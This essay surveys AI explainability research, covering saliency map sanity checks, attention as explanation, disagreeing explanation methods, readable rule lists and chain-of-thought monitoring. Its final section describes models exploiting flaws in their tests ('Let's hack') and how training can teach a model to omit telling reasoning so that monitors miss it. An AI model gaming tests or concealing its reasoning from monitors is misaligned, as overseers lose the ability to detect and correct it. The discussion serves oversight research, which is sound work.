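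Critics can also object that the search treats the entries as independent. A person may be unable to raise their income without changing jobs, and the job change may also affect the score. Wachter and colleagues reply that an accurate model of how entries affect one another is hard to build and to explain to the public. They add that many people will use the explanation to look for mistakes in their data, and a mistake in one entry need not affect the others. This is convincing for someone whose income the lender recorded wrongly, but less so for someone deciding whether to change jobs, especially as the lender may have replaced the model by the time they reapply.

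### Randomising the network

For images, researchers often use saliency maps, which are meant to highlight the parts of a picture that mattered to a network's answer. The simplest kind uses gradients to calculate how much a tiny change to each pixel would change the network's score for a label such as "bird", then highlights the pixels with the largest effect. Other methods adjust this calculation to make the maps clearer.

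A map that highlights a bird looks equally convincing whether it reflects what the network learned or the method merely found the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests to tell these cases apart. In the first, they destroyed what a trained network had learned by replacing its weights with random ones, starting with the layer nearest the output and working back. If the map stays the same, it cannot have depended on what the network learned.

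In the second test, the researchers shuffled the labels on the training images, trained a new network on them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The new network could memorise the shuffled labels, but it could do no better than chance on new images. If a network trained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same explanations as one trained on the correct diagnoses, those explanations could not have anything to do with the relationship between scans and diagnoses.

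Plain gradients passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which takes gradients at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it works back through the network, failed, and so did Guided GradCAM, which combines it with GradCAM. The maps from both guided methods hardly changed when the weights were random.

Integrated gradients, another popular method, gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several groups of layers, a person could still make out the bird in its maps, but whether each pixel counted for or against the answer had become essentially random. An observer judging by eye would have missed this. The researchers also found that some saliency maps looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines and has no access to the network.

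*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the results of these tests depend on the images. If a picture contains one prominent object, a trained network and a random one might both produce maps of that object, and the similarity would reveal little about the method. The paper therefore used images with multiple objects, only one of which determined the right answer. Guided Backpropagation now passed, highlighting the relevant object for the trained network and producing a different map for a random one. Plain gradients also passed, so the test gave no reason to prefer either method.

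*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' results, since Guided Backpropagation modifies the gradients.

The reply weakens the case for rejecting Guided Backpropagation outright, but it doesn't restore confidence in maps that merely look right. A hospital could still run the randomisation test on its own network and scans before showing the maps to doctors. Passing would be only a minimum requirement, because a map can change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong things. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges that researchers generally do not know what the correct map is.

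### The dispute over attention

Many networks that process language contain a component called attention, which seems to explain the network's answers. Attention gives each word a weight, and the network bases its answer on a weighted average of its internal representations of the words. Researchers often displayed these weights as a heat map and treated the highlighted words as the reasons for the answer.

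Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain the answers of networks that read text in sequence. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance. Jain and Wallace compared the weights with gradients and with the effect of deleting each word, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. For film reviews, the average correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with deletion. For messages about baseball or hockey, both were below 0.15. In a simpler network that ignored word order, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65 on both tasks. One likely reason is that a network reading in sequence mixes information from neighbouring words, so the weight on a word may reflect the words around it.

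Jain and Wallace also reasoned that different attention weights should lead to a different answer. In one example, a network gave a film review a score of 0.01 (strongly negative) and put much of its attention on the word "waste". They found another set of weights that emphasised "was" instead and gave the same score. Even shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. They argued that the two sets of weights could not both show what was responsible for the answer.

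Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepting the first finding as convincing but disputing the second. A network calculates its attention weights with a component trained together with the rest of the network, but Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one possible explanation of an answer, not the only one. The average film review in the data had 179 words or word-pieces, which the network had to reduce to a single number, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights gave the same result.

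Wiegreffe and Pinter then checked whether attention mattered to the tasks by forcing the network to give every word the same weight. On two sets of news texts, its score hardly fell, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934, where 1 is perfect. They concluded that these tasks could not settle the question. On the task of identifying diabetes from hospital records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

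In another experiment, they gave the weights to a much simpler network that looked at each word without its context. If the original weights were arbitrary, they should not help it. They also trained a network to imitate the original's answers while using different attention weights, and tried those as well:

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
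|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the imitating network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On all four tasks, the original weights were more useful than equal weights or the weights the simple network learned for itself. They were also more useful than the imitating network's weights on every task except anaemia, where the two performed almost the same. So the original weights do contain information about which words matter.

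This is a good answer to the claim that attention weights are arbitrary, but it does not show that a heat map gives the cause of a particular decision. Deleting a word is a counterfactual test, and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not dispute that attention weights agree poorly with the results of such tests. If a lender sent an applicant a heat map of her application, someone would still need to change the highlighted entries to see whether the decision changed.

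Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, considered only tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance. In experiments with people, they found that attention was still unsuitable for increasing trust in the model and reliance on it. This finding concerns the usefulness of attention maps rather than their faithfulness, but it removes another reason for showing them to people. A survey of the field, *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023), described the debate over attention as unlikely to end soon.

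### Methods that disagree

A lender that uses several methods to explain the same refusal may get different explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described two explanations of a loan refusal that disagreed on whether bankruptcy counted towards or against the refusal.

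The data scientists cared about which features came top, in what order and in which direction. They did not mind if the numbers differed, since the methods use different scales. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. One of them, feature agreement, is the share of top features that two explanations have in common. If two lists of five share three features, their feature agreement is 3/5, or 0.6. Rank agreement counts only shared features that are also in the same position, so if just one of the three is, rank agreement is 0.2. Krishna and colleagues applied their measures to six explanation methods, using four real datasets and eight models, and found that the methods often disagreed.

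Krishna and colleagues also showed 24 data scientists pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, the participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The samples were small, but the participants used explanations in their work. The paper also cites earlier research showing that people can deliberately make after-the-fact explanations misleading.

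Conflicting explanations may both be correct, because the methods measure different things. For example, the applicant's SHAP values were −0.15 for income and −0.25 for debt. If LIME used the same four averages but gave almost no weight to the case where nothing is known, it would report about −0.20 and −0.30, the effects of adding each entry when the other is already known. These add up to −0.50, more than the total fall of 0.40, because LIME describes how the model behaves near this applicant, while SHAP divides up her difference from the average.

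Two explanations can both be correct even if they disagree about whether a feature raises or lowers the score. Suppose a model's score falls as debt rises to £25,000, then recovers slightly as debt rises further. For someone who owes £28,000, debt has lowered the score compared with the average applicant, but a little more debt would raise it. SHAP measures the first effect, and a gradient measures the second.

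This defence works only if the people who read an explanation know which question it answers. Krishna and colleagues cite research by Kaur and colleagues, which found that data scientists did not understand the leading explanation methods well, so we can hardly expect loan applicants to understand them.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often. The approach lets developers control how much the methods disagree, and the paper treats explanations as one of several signals for checking a model. Agreement would spare users an arbitrary choice between conflicting explanations, but it would not establish that the explanations were faithful, because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

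### Criteria that disagree

Researchers have many measures of faithfulness for choosing between explanations, but these conflict too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show this with three existing criteria. Infidelity is the error in an explanation's predictions of how the score will change when the input changes. Sufficiency is how far the score falls when only the entries the explanation picks out remain. Comprehensiveness is how far it falls when those entries are removed. An explanation does well if it has low infidelity, low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

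Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four inputs and a score of 20. Removing the inputs one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three explanations, using the top two inputs from each for the second and third criteria:

| Explanation | Importance given to inputs 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
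| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation is best on one criterion. Explanation A gives the exact effect of removing each input, so its infidelity is zero. But input 1 contributes little without inputs 3 and 4, and the score falls to 1 if only A's top two inputs remain. The example proves that the criteria can conflict, but it doesn't show how often they do in practice. Shanklin and colleagues also cite a study by Tomsett and colleagues, which found that metrics for the faithfulness of saliency maps did not all measure the same thing.

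They argue that none of these criteria is correct for every purpose, because a list of important entries has no definite meaning on its own. "Income and debt" could mean that the decision depended on those entries, or that they were enough to produce it. Until someone specifies which, nobody can say whether the list is accurate. On this view, people should choose a criterion based on the explanation's purpose and the rules that apply to it. Others are more pessimistic. A 2025 study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, quoted by Shanklin and colleagues, concluded that some of these measures "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios".

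A company could exploit this freedom by choosing whichever criterion its explanations pass. Shanklin and colleagues would require it to state and justify its choice. They try this out on a procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons lenders must legally give refused applicants. The procedure uses a version of SHAP that compares the refused applicant with an approved one instead of with the average. Shanklin and colleagues think the best comparison is with someone who only just qualified, since the applicant wants to know where she fell short. The Wells Fargo procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a much stronger applicant.

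They are less sure how the lender should handle entries that matter only in combination. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. SHAP splits the 4 equally between credit history and credit use, so a lender with room for two reasons in its letter would name missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either entry named in the letter. If the lender had recorded her credit use wrongly, the applicant would have no reason to check it after reading the letter.

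Ranking entries by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case. But when either of two bad entries is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one would not remove it, so neither entry would be ranked as a cause. Shanklin and colleagues therefore conclude that the purpose of the letter gives lenders a reason to question SHAP's ranking, but not a rule to replace it.

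## The view that decisions should come from models people can read

A lender with several conflicting explanations for one refusal could avoid choosing between them by using a model that needs no separate explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argued that organisations should use such models for decisions that deeply affect people's lives. If the model is a short set of rules, the rule that led to the refusal is the explanation, and it is faithful because the lender used it to make the decision.

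### The case against a second model

Like Babic and colleagues, Rudin objects to using a simple model to explain an opaque one, as LIME does for a single case. If the simple model's results always matched the opaque model's, a lender could use the simple model to make its decisions and discard the opaque one. An explanation that matches the opaque model for only 90% of applicants is wrong about the other 10%, and an applicant cannot tell which group she is in.

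The lender could check her case by running both models on her application, but two models can give the same answer for different reasons. Rudin imagines a model that uses age and criminal record to predict whether released prisoners will be arrested again. Both are correlated with race in the data, so a second model could match most of the first model's predictions with a rule based on race. A defendant would then read that the system predicted his arrest because he was black, although the original model never used race.

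This argument does not apply to counterfactual explanations, which do not approximate the model. Rudin objects that they leave out too much. Saving money may be easier than finding a better-paid job for one applicant and harder for another, and the lender rarely knows which is easier for a given applicant. A judge may also know something about a case that is missing from the database, but cannot sensibly adjust a risk score without seeing what went into it.

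Yet she accepts partial explanations of readable models. In one of her examples, a lender can refuse an applicant on any one of a long list of grounds, and it shows the applicant only one that applied. That ground would be a real reason for the refusal, though perhaps not the only one.

### A three-rule list

Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, built models short enough to print in full. Rudin was one of the researchers. This list predicts whether a defendant will face a new criminal charge within two years:

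1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict a new charge.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict a new charge.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict a new charge.
4. Otherwise, predict no new charge.

Rule 1 does not apply to a man of 22 with three prior offences, because he is over 20. Rule 2 does apply, so the list predicts a new charge and the remaining rules do not matter. Anyone can work out by hand whether different facts would change the prediction. If he were 24 with the same record, or 22 with one prior offence, the list would predict no new charge.

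A computer program called CORELS found the list by looking for the lowest value of

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the penalty for each extra rule. In the main tests λ was 0.005, so an extra rule had to reduce errors by at least half a percentage point to be worth including. With about 122 candidate conditions, there are 1.8 million ordered ways to choose three and 25 billion ways to choose five. CORELS avoids trying them all. If the first few rules of a list already make so many errors that no ending could beat the best list found so far, it discards every list that starts with those rules. On this problem it took about a minute to find the best list and prove that no other list built from the same conditions had a lower value on the training data.

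A readable model can also be a points score, a tool doctors have long used. Rudin gives one for the risk of arrest within three years of release from prison. It adds a point for people aged 18 to 24, subtracts one for people aged 40 or over, and adds points for prior arrests. A 45-year-old with no prior arrests scores −1, which means a risk of 11.9%. A 30-year-old with none scores 0, a risk of 26.9%, and the highest score, 4, means a risk of 95.3%.

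### The comparison with COMPAS

Courts in the United States use a commercial tool called COMPAS to predict reoffending when deciding bail and parole. It requires more than 130 pieces of information, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Angelino and colleagues compared it with their rule lists on the records of 6,907 people in Broward County, Florida. About 46% of them faced a new charge within two years, so predicting no new charges for anyone would be right about 54% of the time.

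The researchers divided the records into ten parts. They built a list from nine parts, tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. They counted a medium or high COMPAS score as a prediction of a new charge.

| Method | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rule lists | 66.5% | 1.8 points |
| COMPAS | 66.0% | 1.9 points |

The half-point difference is much smaller than the variation between tests, so the result shows only that the rule lists were about as accurate as COMPAS. Both were wrong about a third of the time. Eight other methods, including random forests, which combine many decision trees, did not differ significantly in accuracy either.

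COMPAS is an imperfect test of whether complexity helps, because experts designed its formula by hand and Rudin believes people could understand it if the company published it. The result is therefore mainly evidence against buying a secret formula. The random forest results are better evidence against complexity, although the comparison did not include a neural network.

A short list also gives clerks fewer chances to make mistakes. If they mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

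The rule lists were no fairer than COMPAS by one common measure, since both wrongly predicted new charges much more often for black defendants than for white ones. But readers can see a possible reason in the list, which uses only age, sex and prior offences. Black defendants in the data tended to be younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can then argue about whether a court should use those three factors.

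### Why many models fit equally well

The statistician Leo Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models f, within some class, for which

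L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

where L is the error on the training data, f* is the best model in the class and θ is the extra error that someone is willing to accept. If the best model is wrong in 33% of cases and θ is one percentage point, every model that is wrong in 34% or fewer belongs to the set.

The Florida data provide an example. When Angelino and colleagues let CORELS use only age and prior offences, it found a list that predicts a new charge for anyone with more than three prior offences, and for anyone under 25 with two or three. This list was also about as accurate as COMPAS, but it disagrees with the three-rule list about some people:

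| Defendant | Three-rule list | Age-and-record list |
|---|---|---|
| Man of 19, no prior offences | New charge | No new charge |
| Man of 22, three prior offences | New charge | New charge |
| Man of 24, two prior offences | No new charge | New charge |

*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) explains why a large Rashomon set, the set of accurate models, is likely to contain simple ones. It treats each model as a point, with similar models close together, and assumes that every complex model has a simpler one within a certain short distance, just as a smooth curve can closely follow a wiggly one. If the Rashomon set is large enough to contain a ball with that distance as its radius, the simple model nearest the ball's centre must also be in the set. If the set has room for four separate balls of that size, it contains at least four simple models.

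In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) attributes large Rashomon sets to noise, or randomness in the outcomes. Two borrowers may fill in identical forms, but one repays and the other falls ill and defaults. No model can predict the illness from the form, and a complex model that fits such accidents in the training data will do worse on new borrowers. Developers therefore have to choose from simpler models, a larger share of which perform about equally well.

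According to this argument, an accurate, readable model is likely but not guaranteed, because simple models may not approximate the complex ones closely enough. As a quick check, Semenova and colleagues suggest first running several standard methods on the data. If the methods all perform similarly, the Rashomon set may be large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed.

In lending, readable models seem to perform as well as opaque ones. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin, whose team won a prize with a readable model, reports that the two kinds performed equally well. She also worked on predicting electrical failures in New York, where the methods' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the model helped her team find mistakes in the data, and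 correcting them significantly improved the predictions.

She has proposed banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models were. The ban would be harder to enforce, because a company's failure to find a good readable model doesn't prove that none exists.

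### Images and language

The case for readable models is much weaker for images and language. Outcomes in these problems have little noise, since a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin acknowledges that very complex neural networks dominate such problems. A hospital that wants a readable model to find tumours in scans may therefore have to accept lower accuracy.

For images, Rudin favours networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. One such network identifies a sparrow by matching its head, throat and feathers to stored examples and adding up the similarities. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were adapted from. A person can see which examples the network matched, but the network also learns its measure of similarity, which may be hard to understand.

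A related design, the concept bottleneck model, first detects concepts that people have named and then calculates its answer from them. A lender's version might use "steady income" and "heavy debts". According to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, these models often lose accuracy because they discard useful information outside the named concepts. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which information bypasses the concepts and the model gives accurate answers with explanations that do not reflect how it reached them.

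Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the idea to a language model called Steerling-8B, made by the company Guide Labs. They labelled its training text with more than 33,000 concepts. The score that Steerling gives to each word it might write is a sum:

score = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

At most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones contribute to any score. The model learned the unnamed concepts by itself, and the rest of the score has no interpretation. Named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions, so the share people can read by name is smaller. The researchers tried removing the uninterpreted part, but the model lost too much capability.

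Steerling averaged 51.6 on seven standard tests, while six other open models of similar size averaged between 48.2 and 67.3. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it scored 46.4, and four of the six scored between 63.7 and 65.9. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, so this gap does not isolate the effect of readability. For a fairer comparison, Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concepts. Those with the concepts performed slightly worse, and the difference did not grow with scale. This result is encouraging, but it comes from the company that makes Steerling.

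Madsen and colleagues do not claim that people can understand all of Steerling. An opaque network still determines which concepts are present, and a concept can contain information that its label doesn't suggest. In their example, a concept labelled "sports" also carries information about gender. In a lender's model, "steady income" could also carry information about postcode, and the applicant would get a readable explanation that left out the cause of her refusal.

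Other researchers have tried to make the network itself simpler. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained with most of their weights fixed at zero. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could do the task alone. These parts were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text about equally well. Disabling them severely damaged performance, which is good evidence that the models relied on them.

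*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people could interpret a substantial fraction of the remaining weights one at a time, which they could not do in ordinary models. But the paper reports only "some language modeling capability" in such models, and understanding how a model does a simple task falls far short of understanding how one makes a loan decision.

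### Why this rule and not another

A readable rule, like MYCIN's rule about tetracycline, may not show why anyone chose it. The statistical justification for the three-rule list is that it makes few errors for its length. But the list that uses only age and prior offences has much the same justification, and it gives the opposite prediction for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences. Either list would faithfully explain the prediction it made for him, but not why the court had adopted that list.

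*Can we Agree?* (2023) notes that models with similar accuracy may base their predictions on different features. Small changes in the data can also alter a rule. In the Florida tests, some lists applied the rule about two or three prior offences only to people aged 21 and 22, while others extended it to people aged 23 to 25. Angelino and colleagues warn that their models are "predictive only", so the rule about young men does not show that being young and male causes anyone to commit a crime.

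Rudin considers the choice between equally accurate models an advantage, because experts can pick the one that makes the most sense to them. This choice also gives organisations discretion they could misuse. A lender might have two equally accurate models and choose the one that penalises certain postcodes. An applicant could read the rule and object to it, but she would not know about the alternative unless the lender disclosed it too.

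## The view that a model's written reasoning is worth reading

Readable models have made the least progress in language. But many language models write a chain of thought before they answer, and some researchers think people should read it for signs of trouble. Their case depends more on how much of its work a model has to do in writing than on whether the text accurately describes the model's reasoning.

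### An account and a scratchpad

People who defend the chain of thought may be making either of two claims. One is that the text accurately reports what caused the decision. The other is that the model needs the text as a scratchpad for hard tasks, so it must do much of the work in words that people can read.

Suppose a language model has to decide whether the refused applicant could afford her loan. In this invented example, it writes that she earns £2,400 a month and pays £1,150 in rent and £400 on existing debts, which leaves £850. The new loan would cost £310, leaving £540, and the lender requires £600. The model recommends refusal. If it had to write down £850 to get to £540, the text was part of the calculation, and a reader who notices that the rent is wrong has found a mistake that affected the result.

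The same model may approve applicants with a £60 shortfall if they live in one part of town but not if they live in hers. Her postcode would then be a cause of the refusal, but the text would not mention it. The sums would still be real and the model would still have needed them, so the text would work well as a scratchpad but explain the refusal badly.

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) explain in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* why models need a written scratchpad for hard tasks. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that process text through a fixed stack of layers. Results pass only from lower layers to higher ones, so a higher layer's result can reach the lower layers only if the model writes it out as a token (a small piece of text) and takes it in again as input.

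If each layer counts as roughly one step, a 60-layer network can perform at most 60 steps in a row before it has to write something. A calculation that needs 600 steps in a row takes ten passes through the layers, so it must go through the text at least nine times. A calculation that needs only 40 steps can be done without going through the text at all. The model may still write three paragraphs about it, but they need not have any bearing on the answer.

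This argument shows that the text contains something the model uses, but not that people can understand it. Korbak and colleagues base that further claim on an observed tendency. Models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so they mostly use words the way people do. The argument also doesn't show that the text contains everything relevant, since a model can do part of a hard task in writing and the incriminating part elsewhere.

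### Reading for signs of trouble

Korbak and 40 other researchers, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK's AI Security Institute, wrote a joint paper recommending chain-of-thought monitoring. In this method, an automated system reads a model's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. The developer can then block the model's action, replace it with a safer one or look into it further.

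Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that monitoring a model's written reasoning will work. Models need to reason in writing on some tasks, and they tend to do so even when they don't need to. Models that exploited flaws in their tests or manipulated data have often said so in their reasoning, in phrases such as "Let's hack". Monitors that read the reasoning can therefore catch misbehaviour that a monitor of actions alone would miss. The reasoning has also helped researchers notice broken tests and models that had realised they were being tested. Korbak and colleagues admit that they do not know how many of these successes depended on the need to reason in writing rather than the tendency to do so, which matters because a later model could lose that tendency.

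A model's need to write out its reasoning protects people best against misconduct that takes long planning, such as hidden sabotage. Korbak and colleagues think that many of the most severe risks involve such planning, but they leave open whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, especially as people trust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks. Refusing a loan because of a postcode takes hardly any reasoning, so a chain of thought that shows no misconduct should reassure a lender much less than a laboratory worried about an elaborate plot. Reading can also miss misconduct when the text is complete, because truthful reasoning can accompany collusion.

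A model's written reasoning can be useful for monitoring without matching the cause of every decision. It has to provide what researchers call monitorability, which OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that has the same intention but leaves it out.

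*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness and proposes easy-to-run measures of two aspects, legibility and coverage. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Another language model scores both. The affordability calculation would score well on each, since anyone can follow the sums and they lead to a refusal. A high score would not rule out that the postcode affected the decision, so a lender would still have to change the postcode and run the application again.

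### Explanations that leave things out

A widely cited forum essay, *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, objects to the habit of dismissing chains of thought (CoT) because experiments have shown them to be unfaithful. It mainly argues that no explanation, human or machine, lists every influence on a decision. People do not know all the influences on their own choices, and writing down even the ones they know could take an enormous number of words. Yet we do not usually call a person's explanation worthless because it is incomplete.

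The essay also argues that the experiments test whether a model's answer depends on anything besides the text, while most people take faithfulness to mean that the text matches how the model reached its answer. Researchers usually can't check for that match, because nobody knows how the model reached the answer. If a question is easy, a model may know the answer before it writes anything and so fail the test, even though the text correctly reports the reasoning that led to the answer. A model can also pass the test and still mislead its readers, if the answer depends on the text in a way they would not expect.

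Lanham and colleagues (2023) corrupted a model's written reasoning and checked whether its answer changed. The essay compares this to a psychology study with a machine that controls the subject's voice. The experimenter asks which language most people in Paris speak. The subject hears herself say that Paris is in France, that everyone in France speaks Italian, and that the language most people speak in Paris is... The machine then switches off, and she has to finish the sentence. If she says "French", she is telling the truth, but she counts as unfaithful under the test because she ignored the reasoning the machine made her say.

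Lanham and colleagues found that larger models did worse on such tests, but this may be because more questions are easy for larger models. They considered this explanation and measured how often a model's answer changed when it wrote no reasoning. This closely predicted how the model did on the other tests, which suggests that the models that looked unfaithful often did not need the scratchpad. METR made a related argument in reply to experiments that plant hints in a question. The essay's writer later retracted the description of another experiment, by Turpin and colleagues, but maintained the overall conclusion.

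The comparison with people answers a demand for completeness, but it doesn't help the loan applicant, who needs to know only the influence that would have reversed the decision. The shoppers who chose stockings by position left only position out of their explanations, but it was the cause of their choice. The essay allows for such failures and recommends reading the text in good faith without trusting it blindly.

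The essay's positive argument is that the chain of thought is part of the model's computation and happens to be in English, whereas LIME only approximates the model. Writing helps models solve problems, and the content matters, since a model that writes a long row of dots instead does not ordinarily get the same benefit. Researchers can train a model to make some use of the dots, but dots carry no results from one step to the next, so they do not allow a longer chain of steps. The essay adds that researchers who study a network's internal computation face a difficulty similar to the one in Lanham's tests. When they disable one part of a network, another part sometimes compensates, and they do not conclude that their methods are useless.

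### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

The essay predicts that chains of thought will become unfaithful when training discourages a model from revealing its reasoning. Developers could create this pressure while trying to make a model safer. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If the grader scores only the final answer, training doesn't reward the model for making its reasoning look good.

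Suppose a lender trains a model this way and wants it to ignore postcodes. With invented figures, a model that uses the postcode earns an average of 0.90 for accuracy, and one that ignores it earns 0.85. The lender could add a penalty of 0.50 either for mentioning the postcode in the reasoning or for making a decision that depends on it:

| What the model does | Accuracy only | Penalty for mentioning the postcode | Penalty for depending on the postcode |
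|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the postcode and mentions it | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Uses the postcode without mentioning it | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Ignores the postcode | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

If a lender penalises its model for mentioning the postcode, the model scores highest by using the postcode without mentioning it. The word would disappear from the reasoning, and the lender might conclude that it had solved the problem when it had only removed the evidence. If the lender instead penalises decisions that depend on the postcode, the model scores highest by ignoring it. But the lender has to know what to test for, and developers often start reading a model's reasoning because they don't know that.

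The pressure can also be indirect. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights may produce both the reasoning and the final answer, so training the answer to please people can change the reasoning too. If raters see the reasoning, it may affect their ratings. Developers may also use the reasoning to find and fix flaws in their training tasks, and over many rounds this could favour models whose reasoning reveals less.

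Even if developers leave the text alone, it may become harder to read. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't require a model to keep writing in clear English, and earlier research found that models trained this way can drift away from it. Korbak and colleagues call the opportunity fragile partly for this reason, and partly because new kinds of network might do long reasoning without writing any of it down.

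They would accept a small loss of monitorability in exchange for a dramatic improvement in a model's behaviour. Grading the model's reasoning, for example, might teach it to reason more safely. They make no recommendation on whether developers should show the reasoning to users. Showing it would let more people report problems, but would also give a company worried about its reputation a motive to train the model to write reasoning that looks safe.

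In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning that recommend hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is meant to avoid teaching models to evade the monitors that read the reasoning, since a grader that could see it might reward a model for leaving something out.

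OpenAI disclosed that graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought during some of the training of recent models, and offered evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. This provides some reassurance about one accident, but it does not establish how much grading of its reasoning a model can undergo before that reasoning becomes less informative.

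### What developers reported in 2026

OpenAI's assessment of monitorability became more pessimistic over a year. In December 2025, OpenAI reported that models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to harm monitorability meaningfully. It also found that a smaller model could match a larger one by reasoning for longer, and would be easier to monitor. This would require extra computing, which OpenAI called a "monitorability tax". In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this limitation as reassuring.

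In April OpenAI released data and code for its monitorability tests and added results for several older models to its published safety reports. Korbak and colleagues had asked developers to report such results. Shared tests would let outsiders compare models.

In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI said that preserving monitorability remained a core goal, but that auditors also needed techniques that go beyond reading the chain of thought.

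Part of the dispute over Astra concerned its design. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses looped transformers, which run text through the same layers several times. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that looping lets a model think for longer before it writes each token. In the earlier arithmetic, a network that ran its 60 layers four times could perform 240 consecutive steps between tokens, so the 600-step calculation would have to pass through the text only twice instead of nine times. The scratchpad argument would still hold, but for fewer tasks.

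Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. Both men had signed the 2025 statement. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that its signatories asked developers to report this kind of change.

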